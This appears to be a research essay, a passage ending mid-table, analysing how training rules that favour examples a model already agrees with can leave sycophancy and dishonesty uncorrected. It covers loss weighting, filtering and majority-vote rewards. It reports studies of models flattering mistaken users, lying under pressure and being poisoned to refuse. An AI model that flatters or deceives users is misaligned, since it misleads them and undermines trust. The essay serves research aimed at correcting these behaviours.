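# Do training methods that favour examples a model already agrees with leave sycophancy, unsafe compliance and dishonesty uncorrected?

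## Why favouring agreement might preserve bad behaviour

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text (pretraining), then learns from examples of how an assistant should behave (post-training). If the resulting model has a bad habit, such as flattering users or helping them commit crimes, developers usually train it further on examples of better behaviour. But many training methods, for sound engineering reasons, give more weight to examples to which the model already assigns a high probability. A model with a bad habit assigns a low probability to examples of the better behaviour, so these methods give those examples less weight.

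In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave Google's Flan-PaLM models 2,500 false additions, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked whether they agreed. All but the smallest model disagreed nearly every time. When the prompt also included a user who endorsed the false sum, in one example a professor of mathematics, all the models tended to change their answers and agree with the user.

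Suppose a developer now writes a training example in which the assistant politely tells the professor that his sum is wrong. The model gives that reply a low probability because it currently agrees instead. A rule that reduces the influence of improbable replies therefore reduces the influence of this correction. The rule uses only the probability, which may be just as low for an annotator's mistake.

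Training on corrective examples can reduce sycophancy. Wei and colleagues took true and false claims from 17 public datasets, attached a user's opinion to each, and made the right answer depend only on whether the claim was true. After a short round of training, the larger models almost always rejected false sums, whatever the user's opinion, although the training data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model instead agreed with everything. The researchers also filtered the data by agreement, dropping every claim that the model got wrong when no user opinion was given. Without that filter, one of the larger models behaved erratically. The filter tested the model on the claim alone. If it had used the full prompt, including the user's opinion, it would have removed the examples in which the model sided with a mistaken user, which are the ones that correct sycophancy.

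### Loss, preference pairs and four kinds of method

Agreement here means the degree to which the model, before an update, already assigns high probability to the target answer or ranks a pair of answers the way their label does. A corrective example is a correctly labelled example whose target contradicts what the model now tends to do. The prior is the model's set of tendencies before the training step under discussion.

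Developers usually measure how much a model disagrees with a training example by the loss. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce given answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token at 90 percent adds about 0.1 and a token at 1 percent adds about 4.6. Training then uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the model so that the loss falls. In ordinary SFT, improbable tokens therefore have the most influence on the adjustment.

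Other methods train on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. A preference pair can also be corrective, as when the frank answer is labelled better but the model favours the flattering one.

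Even routine fine-tuning data are slightly less probable to a model than its own output. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a probability of 71 percent for tokens in such data, against 76 percent for tokens the model sampled itself. Tokens in corrective examples should have much lower probabilities, in the range where four families of methods intervene.

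Small-loss filtering keeps the examples with the lowest loss and discards the rest, on the grounds that examples a model cannot fit are often mislabelled. Hard-example down-weighting shrinks the gradient of examples or tokens that the model gives low probability, chiefly to stop it from forgetting general skills while it trains on a narrow task. A confidence-based curriculum chooses or orders examples by the model's confidence or success rate, because training on problems far too hard for the model can become unstable or stall. Self-training uses the model's own outputs, or rewards computed from them, where outside labels are missing. One common form, the majority-vote reward, rewards sampled answers that match the most common answer among the samples.

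Experiments support these reasons. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied "confident conflicts", which are tokens the model gives a low probability while putting nearly all its probability on something else. In their example, a model strongly predicts the word "ball" but has to learn "truncated icosahedron". When they excluded such tokens from training, forgetting nearly vanished on their benchmarks. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) instead multiplies the loss by the model's probability for the target, and reports steadier updates and better generalisation.

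The polite reply to the professor would also be a confident conflict if the model is sure that it should agree. Diao and colleagues tested mathematics, medicine and tool use, where a model's confident knowledge is mostly worth protecting. A confident habit of flattery is not worth protecting, but the model's probabilities don't distinguish it from confident knowledge.

### Sycophancy, unsafe compliance and dishonesty

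Sycophancy is siding with or flattering the user against the facts or sound judgement. Different measures of it do not always rise and fall together, and three benchmarks recur below. In SycEval, the model answers a mathematical or medical question and the user then objects in four increasingly forceful styles, the last of which includes a citation. Its regressive rate is the share of cases in which the model drops a right answer for a wrong one. In the Perez benchmark, a user describes their beliefs and asks the model to pick one of two positions on a matter of opinion. A score of 50 percent is neutral. ELEPHANT uses open-ended requests for advice, including posts by people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. A second model marks whether the reply validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

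Unsafe compliance is carrying out a harmful request that the model should refuse. The common measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity well. If one study counts an attack as successful when any of many attempts works, and another allows only one attempt, comparing their rates is like comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival under another. Experiments that compare two training methods therefore need to use the same prompts, number of attempts and judge for both.

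Laboratories also report how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect safety score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of plainly harmful requests in seven languages and refused 0 percent of harmless requests about the same sensitive subjects. In the company's consumer app, where the model also receives written safety instructions, the figures are 99.53 and 0.34 percent. Those instructions reduced harmful answers without changing the model's weights, so a test of a training method has to keep them the same.

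A model is dishonest when it asserts something it represents as false. An honest model can still be wrong, and inventing a reference because it has no idea of the right one is a different kind of mistake from lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asks a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as its belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say something else, for example in a press statement. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. Evasions do not count, nor do cases in which the model showed no stable belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a training method that makes a model better informed does not necessarily make it more honest.

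The categories overlap. A model that rejects the professor's sum when asked plainly but endorses it in front of him is sycophantic and comes close to lying. It would not be lying if the professor had changed what the model represents as true, which is why Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that offer "new evidence" from their benchmark. Anthropic found a clearer case in Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. When it judged the harm to be low, it followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did.

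### Corrected, left as it was, or made stronger

Suppose a model gives in to a mistaken user on 60 percent of test questions. A developer trains two copies of it on the same data, which include corrective examples. The first copy is trained with every example at full weight, and the second under a rule that favours examples the model already agrees with. The first copy's rate falls to 20 percent.

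If the second run also ends near 20, the behaviour is corrected and the rule did no harm. If it ends at 58, the rule has caused entrenchment, meaning that the behaviour survived because the method gave too little weight to the examples that would have changed it. If it ended at 75, that would be amplification, meaning that the behaviour became more frequent or stronger through training. Evidence for entrenchment does not establish amplification, which is a stronger claim.

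Claims of correction, entrenchment and amplification each need different evidence. To show correction, a researcher must test the model before and after training, using prompts that were not in the training data, and check that it has not merely learned to contradict everyone. To show entrenchment, the researcher must compare the result with a plain run, trained without the agreement rule. A rate of bad behaviour that stays at 60% under the rule proves little if it would have stayed there anyway because the data held too few corrections or none. To show amplification, the researcher must measure a rise, and to attribute it to the rule, must show that the plain run did not produce it.

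The last requirement matters because data alone can amplify a habit. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the open model OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12 percent after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. Half of the DPO data paired answers from a large model, labelled better, with answers from a small one. The pairs contained no open sycophancy, but the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35 percent, which fell to 0.6 percent when the labels were reversed. The rise was therefore caused by which model's answers were labelled better, and it occurred without a filter or curriculum.

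### What the model already does before each stage

An agreement rule can only preserve tendencies the model already has when the rule is first applied. If sycophancy first appeared in preference training, a rule applied during SFT would preserve little of it. Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, since human raters often like answers that agree with them. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy in open models at successive points in training.

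In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the three sycophancy benchmarks on three model families whose developers had released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
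| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

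In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score was already at least 92 percent of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were for OLMo 3. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on Perez, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automatic checks rather than human preferences.

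The 92 percent figure is somewhat generous, because a neutral score on Perez is 50. Measured from there, the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 had 83 percent of its later excess. The figure also depends on the benchmark. Dividing the 12 percent Blank and colleagues report by their 32 percent would put the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 at 38 percent of its later score. Their test used general-knowledge questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, and averaged over eleven ways of objecting. Both studies found that under pushback on factual questions, preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 slightly less so. Yang and colleagues also caution that much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had already undergone preference training, so human preferences may have entered the open models that way.

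In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested two forms of sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, using 13 checkpoints from five lineages (each a base model and its descendants). When the prompt included a wrong claim alongside the question, every base model already deferred to it, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, much as its descendants did. When the user instead objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), the base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base. This capitulation was present from SFT onward. In Tülu 3 it peaked after SFT and DPO then reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

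They also separated how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. An answer's lead is the margin, in log-probability, by which the model prefers it to the wrong answer the user suggests. The model can switch to the user's answer only if the claim moves it by at least that much. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger. As a result, post-trained models often change their answers less in a single turn than their base models do, even though the claim moves them at least as far. This protection largely failed in conversation. When the user replied with a specific wrong answer, OLMo 2 switched on all of its most firmly held items at every post-training stage. Such a model would give a very low probability to a corrective example in which it keeps its answer, even when it is nearly certain of the fact.

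Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, mostly on short moral stories, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. They then subtracted the changes of verdict that occurred without pressure from the user. In most lineages, both deference and capitulation appeared before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion on the rate of changed verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just as instruction-style data was introduced in a late phase of pretraining. Across lineages, the effect changed by a median of 11 points between the base and final models, rising in some and falling in others.

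The studies disagree about how base models respond to pushback. Yao and colleagues found that they mostly hold firm, Huang and Cai found that they already yield, and in the SycEval rows above the base models have higher scores than their SFT successors. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Yao and colleagues challenged an answer that the model had chosen itself, and offered no argument. Huang and Cai challenged a verdict that the model may never have favoured. SycEval adds justifications and citations, and a judge model has to grade the base models' free text, which is often malformed. The studies also tested different models. Yao and colleagues did not include OLMo 3, which has instruction-style pretraining data, but the other two studies did. All three found substantial sycophancy before preference training begins, which is the most important point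 here. They did not trace unsafe compliance or dishonesty.

Huang and Cai found that how much a model yields to pressure overall is a poor guide to which questions it yields on. The base model predicted almost nothing of the final model's pattern beyond what answers given without pressure already revealed. The SFT checkpoint predicted part of that pattern and the DPO checkpoint most of it. Two models released from the same Llama 3.1 8B base also responded differently to a story whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user's opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 percent in one model and from 49 to 60 percent in the other. A filter that scores examples with the base model would therefore keep and discard different corrections than one that scores them with the SFT checkpoint, even if both checkpoints are equally sycophantic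 on average.

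## What agreement weighting does to a correction

How much influence a rule leaves to a correction depends on how it turns the model's probability into a weight. One family of losses covers many of the rules that developers use in fine-tuning. If the model gives the target token a probability p, the loss is

f(p) = (1 − p^a) / a,

where the developer chooses the number a. As a approaches 0, this becomes −log p, the ordinary loss. At a = 1 it is simply 1 − p. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, used the family to train image classifiers on partly wrong labels, and Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, applied it to SFT.

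A language model first computes a raw score, the logit, for every possible token, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising the target's logit by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. Raising p in turn lowers the loss at the rate p^(a−1). The product of the two is the gradient weight, which is how hard the example pushes up the correct logit:

weight = p^a (1 − p).

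| Probability of the target | a = 0 (ordinary loss) | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | Ordinary loss with a cutoff at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If the model gives the reply that corrects the professor's sum a probability of 2 percent, the ordinary loss gives that reply almost the largest possible weight. At a = 1, the reply gets a fiftieth of that weight, because the weight is multiplied by the model's own probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* uses essentially the a = 1 version, multiplying the loss by that probability. Larger values of a shift the weight further towards answers the model already prefers. The weight peaks at p = a/(1 + a), which is 50 percent for a = 1 and 91 percent for a = 10, a setting that Li and colleagues also tried.

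A higher learning rate doesn't undo this, because it multiplies every example's weight by the same number. Under the ordinary loss, a target the model gives 2 percent probability has about twice the weight of one at 50 percent. At a = 1, it has about a thirteenth of the weight at any learning rate.

A cutoff is harsher because it gives zero weight to every target below a set probability. Li and colleagues tested a cutoff of 20 percent. Zhang and Sabuncu used 50 percent, but warned against applying it from the start, because an untrained classifier gives low probabilities to nearly everything and the cutoff would discard most of the data. A language model with a bad habit, however well trained otherwise, also gives low probabilities to the examples that would correct the habit, so a cutoff could discard them.

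### How long a correction takes

Suppose that the model has only two possible replies to the professor, one that corrects him and one that endorses his sum, and that it corrects him with probability p. The log-odds of the correction are z = log(p/(1 − p)), so z = 0 means an even chance. If the developer trains on this one example in very small steps, z rises at a speed equal to the weight:

dz/dt = p^a (1 − p).

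Here t is the amount of training, meaning the number of steps times their size. The time needed to reach an even chance is the integral of 1 divided by this speed, from the starting value of z up to 0. Since p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the two integrals are

a = 0: T = ∫ (1 + e^z) dz = [z + e^z]

a = 1: T = ∫ (2 + e^z + e^(−z)) dz = [2z + e^z − e^(−z)]

If the starting probability is 2 percent, z = −3.89. The first integral is then 1 + 3.89 − 0.02, or about 4.9 units of time, and the second is 7.78 − 0.02 + 49, or about 57. The 49 is the odds against the correction (98 to 2), and it dominates as the starting probability falls.

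| Starting probability | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | Cutoff at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 | 15 | 57 | never |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 64 | 1,013 | never |

At a = 1, the correction therefore takes 12 times as long as under the ordinary loss when it starts at 2 percent, and 128 times as long when it starts at 0.1 percent. Most of that time is spent on the first few percentage points. From a 2 percent start, the a = 1 run has only reached 2.2 percent when the ordinary run reaches 50 percent. A developer who stopped both runs then would find one habit half corrected and the other almost unchanged, although the a = 1 run would also have reached 50 percent with more training. Under the cutoff, the weight is zero at the start, so the example never moves the model.

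The pattern also holds with more than two replies. For any model in which the gradient of log p stays within fixed bounds, Lin and Ie (2026) proved in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* that the time needed to climb from a small starting probability p grows like log(1/p) under the ordinary loss and like 1/p at a = 1. They also showed that reinforcement learning minimises the a = 1 loss when it gives a reward of 1 for exactly the right answer and 0 for anything else. Such training is therefore slow to correct a firm habit even with a perfect checker, and in their tests it scored zero when the model almost never produced a right answer at the start.

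Slower learning can also protect a model from wrong labels. Lin and Ie found that lowering a speeds up the learning of wrong and right labels by the same factor. When they corrupted a fifth of the labels in one dataset, accuracy fell by six to seven points with the ordinary loss but by less than one with a = 0.25. Slow learning is a drawback when the labels are clean. Zhang and Sabuncu's image classifier was still less accurate after 2,000 passes through clean data at a = 1 than after seven passes with the ordinary loss.

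Li and colleagues give a theorem about which loss reduces errors faster at the start of training. The a = 1 loss is faster if the model already gives most of its probability to the true or labelled tokens, and the ordinary loss is faster if the model spreads its probability evenly. A firm bad habit fits neither condition, because the model gives most of its probability to wrong tokens. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but the weights above favour the ordinary loss there even more strongly than when probability is spread evenly, provided the labels are right.

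### Mixed data and help from other examples

The examples so far have all pointed the same way, but real data may include some replies that flatter the user and some that correct him. The choice of loss then affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. If a share s of the replies to a prompt are corrective, Lin and Ie's result puts the final odds of a correction at (s/(1 − s)) raised to the power 1/(1 − a), for a below 1. With 30 percent corrective replies, the final probability of a correction is 30 percent under the ordinary loss, about 16 percent at a = 0.5, and near zero for a close to 1. With 70 percent corrective replies, it is about 84 percent at a = 0.5. A soft weight therefore exaggerates the majority in the data in the long run, even if the model initially gave that kind of reply a low probability.

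A cutoff instead favours the model's starting habit, even when most of the training data contradict it. If nine replies in ten correct the professor and one endorses him, and the model gives the correction a probability of 2 percent, a cutoff at 20 percent removes all nine corrections and keeps the endorsement. Training then pushes the model only towards more flattery, though weakly. Very large values of a have the same effect without a cutoff. With the same data and a = 10, a model that starts with a probability below about 44 percent for the correction moves away from it.

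The calculation also leaves out generalisation from other prompts, which can matter more than the example itself. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured this in reinforcement learning on mathematics. At ordinary batch sizes, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that prompt. The rest came from other prompts in the batch, because they all adjust the same parameters. A model can therefore still learn a correction that gets no weight if other examples train the same behaviour.

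Some evidence suggests this could happen with sycophancy. Wei and colleagues' models stopped endorsing false sums after training on data that contained no arithmetic. If a model corrected an unreliable stranger 40 percent of the time and a professor 2 percent of the time, a cutoff at 20 percent would keep only the examples with strangers. Training on them might raise the probability of correcting professors until the examples with professors pass the cutoff too.

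Training on similar examples can raise the probability of a correction that gets little weight itself, but only if the model already finds some of those examples easy. Lin and Ie proved that if every example starts with a low probability, none can be learned faster than a limit set by the easiest one, however much training on each example raises the probability of the others. If the model flatters everyone, a rule that drops examples below a probability cutoff removes all the corrections to flattery at once. The weight of a single correction then matters less than whether the rule suppresses all similar corrections together.

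### Selection by a score

Many methods sample answers from the model, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely, rather than training on fixed target answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, developers train a reward model on preference pairs and then train the language model to score well under it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a rule for how selecting answers by score affects a behaviour.

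They considered training that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the selection. The exact change in how often a behaviour occurs is its covariance with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers, divided by the average of e^(βr). When β is small, this is close to β times the covariance between the behaviour and the score itself. The covariance is positive if answers that show the behaviour score higher on average than answers that don't. For a behaviour present in a share p of the samples, it equals

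p(1 − p) × (average score with the behaviour − average score without it).

Suppose that 70 percent of a model's sampled replies to a mistaken user are flattering and the rest are frank. A score that gives 1 to replies on the majority side and 0 to the others then favours flattery. The covariance between flattery and this score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a selection strength of 0.1 raises the rate of flattery by about two percentage points. An external check that gives 1 to frank replies and 0 to flattering ones has a covariance of −0.21 and lowers the rate by about two points. If 30 percent of the replies are flattering instead, the majority is frank, so both scores have a covariance of −0.21 and both reduce flattery.

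| Flattering replies before | Score | Covariance | Flattering replies after, at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Majority | +0.21 | 86% |
| 70% | External check | −0.21 | 46% |
| 30% | Majority | −0.21 | 14% |
| 30% | External check | −0.21 | 14% |

The external check pushes the model in the same direction whatever its habit. The majority score works just as well, but only when the habit already appears in a minority of the model's answers to that question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same threshold for questions with two possible answers, where the model's majority is right if and only if each sample is right more than half the time. The threshold is slightly less sharp when the vote uses only a few samples. With the model that flatters 70 percent of the time, flattery wins 84 percent of five-sample votes.

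The effect of repeating the procedure depends on the reference point. If training always measures change against the original model, the flattery rate stays at 86 percent however often the developer repeats it. This agrees with the finding in *SIMIT* (2026) that a fixed reference suppresses a correct minority without causing a cumulative collapse. If each round starts from the result of the last one, the rate is 86 percent after one round, 95 percent after two and 98 percent after three. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) and *PowerFlow* (2026) both prove that repeating training this way converges on the starting model's most common answer, though the first assumes that the majority doesn't change along the way.

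These results treat each question separately, and Wilson and colleagues' finding about batches applies here too. In their experiment, a batch of majority-vote rewards still favoured the right answer on 82 percent of the prompts where the majority was wrong, because errors that differ from prompt to prompt largely cancel out. A larger batch doesn't remove errors that all push the model in the same direction. Mistakes in algebra may well vary enough to cancel out, but sycophancy is probably closer to a shared error, since every flattering majority pushes the model towards siding with the user.

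The covariance rule also describes only the end point an ideal optimiser would reach and does not predict how long training takes to reach it. At a selection strength of 3.9, a perfect check would raise the share of frank replies from 2 percent to 50 percent. In practice, training can reward only the frank replies that the model produces, and when 2 percent of replies are frank, a set of 16 samples contains none about 72 percent of the time.

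### When preference training raises sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues applied the rule to prompts in which the user holds a false belief. The behaviour here is agreement with the user, not the model's agreement with a training example. By their condition for weak selection, sycophancy rises if the reward model scores agreeing replies higher on average than correcting ones. This can happen at any starting rate above 0 and below 100 percent, so a biased reward model, unlike a majority vote, can spread a behaviour that only a minority of samples show.

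They traced the bias to the preference pairs. Only pairs that set an agreeing reply against a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour either kind. In the simplest case, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing reply in such pairs. If labellers choose it 60 percent of the time in every pair, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and training amplifies sycophancy.

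Selection can reduce sycophancy even when labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies beat the corrections 60 percent of the time, and the tenth loses 99 percent of the time. Labellers still prefer agreement in 54 percent of comparisons, but the average log-odds of agreement winning are slightly negative, so weak selection reduces sycophancy. Strong selection can increase it instead, because the result depends increasingly on the few highest-scoring replies of each kind.

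Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many factual questions where the user was mistaken, then scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When they then sampled several replies from another model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the rest. This supports the predicted direction, although the agreeing and correcting replies came from different written instructions, so the reward models may partly have favoured a more encouraging style. A bias that varies between prompts also fits the mixed effects of preference training that Yang and colleagues found in open models.

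As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing replies and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. If every agreeing reply scores 1 and every correcting reply scores 0, the penalty is 1 and cancels the advantage exactly. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, the result is the closest to what ordinary preference training would have produced.

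The penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy, but where it is active it keeps sycophancy at its starting rate. A model that flattered users 70 percent of the time before preference training would still do so afterwards, and correcting it would take a larger penalty or a reward that favours frankness. The method also needs a detector that recognises when a user holds a false belief and when a reply endorses it, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal when choosing the best of several replies reduced sycophancy.

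### Predictions for the experiments

If these calculations carry over to real training, a soft weight such as p^a should delay a correction rather than prevent it. The difference from unweighted training should be greatest for the corrections to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and should shrink with more training as long as corrections outnumber examples of the habit.

With a cutoff, more training on the same correction should not help. The habit should persist until other examples raise the model's agreement with the correction above the cutoff, and it may slowly grow if the data also contain examples of the habit.

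Scores based on the model's own majority should amplify a behaviour only on questions where most samples already show it. If a model is usually sycophantic towards professors but not towards strangers, the same training run could make it more sycophantic towards professors and less so towards strangers, unless one change generalises to the other group. If a behaviour becomes more common on questions where most samples did not show it, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as a biased reward model or the training data.

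## Small-loss filtering: wrong labels and corrections look alike

Small-loss filtering applies a cutoff like the one above to whole examples instead of single tokens. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers trained on data with many wrong labels, and it works well there. Its success depends on an assumption about what a network learns first, and that assumption holds only partly for a pretrained model.

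### Clean labels first

A network that starts from random weights tends to fit correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones. A thousand photographs of cats labelled "cat" push the parameters in similar directions, but a cat labelled "truck" has to be memorised individually, which happens after enough passes through the data. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reports this pattern in training on handwritten digits, some with wrong labels. Test accuracy rose to a high level, then slowly fell as the wrong labels were memorised. Until that memorisation begins, a high loss is good evidence that a label is wrong.

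The filter works batch by batch. The network computes the loss of every example in the batch, keeps the share R with the lowest losses, and updates its weights on those alone. Han and colleagues set the share by

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1),

where T counts passes through the data and τ is the estimated share of wrong labels. If 45 percent of the labels are wrong, the network trains on 95.5 percent of each batch in the first pass and on 55 percent from the tenth pass onward.

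A network that filters its own training data can reinforce its own errors. If it keeps an example with a wrong label, training lowers the loss on that example, so the network is likely to keep it again. Co-teaching therefore trains two networks with different random starting weights. Each picks the low-loss examples in a batch, and the other trains on them. Because the two make somewhat different mistakes, each removes some of the errors the other would have kept.

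The table shows test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after the researchers corrupted the training labels. The single-network filter is a form of self-paced learning.

| Wrong labels | No filter | One network filters for itself | Two networks filter for each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all classes | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
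| 45%, always the same wrong class | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |

These gains are large but shrink on harder data. With 100 classes and the 45 percent corruption, training with two networks reached 34.8 percent accuracy, compared with 32.0 percent without a filter.

Discarding more examples than were mislabelled also sometimes improved accuracy. On the handwritten digits with 45 percent of labels wrong, dropping 56 percent of each batch instead of 45 raised accuracy from 87.6 to 97.9 percent, while dropping 68 percent lowered it to 69.5. A developer who tunes the filter for average accuracy may therefore discard many correct but hard examples.

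In all these tests, the researchers assigned the wrong labels regardless of how hard each image was to classify. The networks also started with no learned behaviour that a training example could contradict.

### What a pretrained model finds easy

If a pretrained model already flatters users, flattering replies have a low loss from the start, whether or not they are right. An early low loss may still indicate a clean label when the skill is new to the model, but when the model already has the behaviour, it mostly indicates that the example matches the habit. A second network helps less here, because two copies of the same pretrained model share the habit.

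*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on a small scale by fine-tuning Llama 7B on 10,000 examples, 1 percent of which were planted to teach the model unwarranted refusals. Dropping the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48 percent of the planted examples, about as many as random deletion would have. The paper conjectures that the model had already learned to refuse during alignment training, so the planted refusals did not produce unusually high loss. This explanation is untested, but it fits the argument above.

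Ordinary label noise can also defeat the filter when the network is a language model. In *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025) corrupted the labels in a dataset of questions classified by type. Small-loss selection had a precision of 81 percent when 20 percent of the labels were wrong, and 60 percent when 40 percent were wrong. If precision has its usual meaning here, the share of kept examples with correct labels, then keeping every example would have given 80 and 60 percent. Yuan and colleagues attribute the result to a cycle in which a poor first selection distorts the losses used to make the next one.

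Suppose a developer has 1,000 training examples for an assistant that flatters its users. In 900 of them, the label is right and close to what the model would have written anyway. Another 50 have wrong labels, and the last 50 are corrections, in which the assistant contradicts a mistaken user. Those 100 examples have the highest losses, so dropping the highest-loss tenth removes all of them. The share of right labels rises from 95 to 100 percent, but no corrections remain. Deleting 100 examples at random would have left about 45 corrections.

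A benchmark's average score could improve as a result. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 questions involve a mistaken user. Trained on all the data, the model answers 90 percent of the other 980 questions correctly and corrects 16 of the 20 users, for a total of 898. Trained on the filtered data, it answers 92 percent of the ordinary questions correctly but corrects only 2 users, for a total of about 904. The score rises by half a point while the correction rate falls from 80 to 10 percent. Neither the benchmark score nor a check of the remaining labels would reveal that the habit has become entrenched.

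Real losses would overlap more than this. The filter would keep some corrections because the model already partly agrees with them, and training on those might teach it the rest.

### Rare groups and planted examples

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, faced a similar problem with image and text classifiers and did roughly the opposite of small-loss filtering. They trained a classifier briefly, collected the training examples it got wrong, and then trained a second classifier on data that repeated those examples many times. Their datasets contained misleading shortcuts, such as the background in Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear in front of water and those photographed on land make up about 1 percent of the training data. The "worst group" below is the one on which ordinary training did worst, and all figures are percentages.

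| Dataset | Worst-group examples the first classifier got wrong | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary → repeated errors | Average accuracy, ordinary → repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs) | 87.5 | 72.6 → 86.7 | 97.3 → 93.3 |
| CelebA (faces) | 94.7 | 47.2 → 81.1 | 95.6 → 88.0 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.1 | 67.9 → 72.6 | 82.4 → 78.6 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 96.9 | 57.4 → 69.3 | 92.6 → 91.1 |

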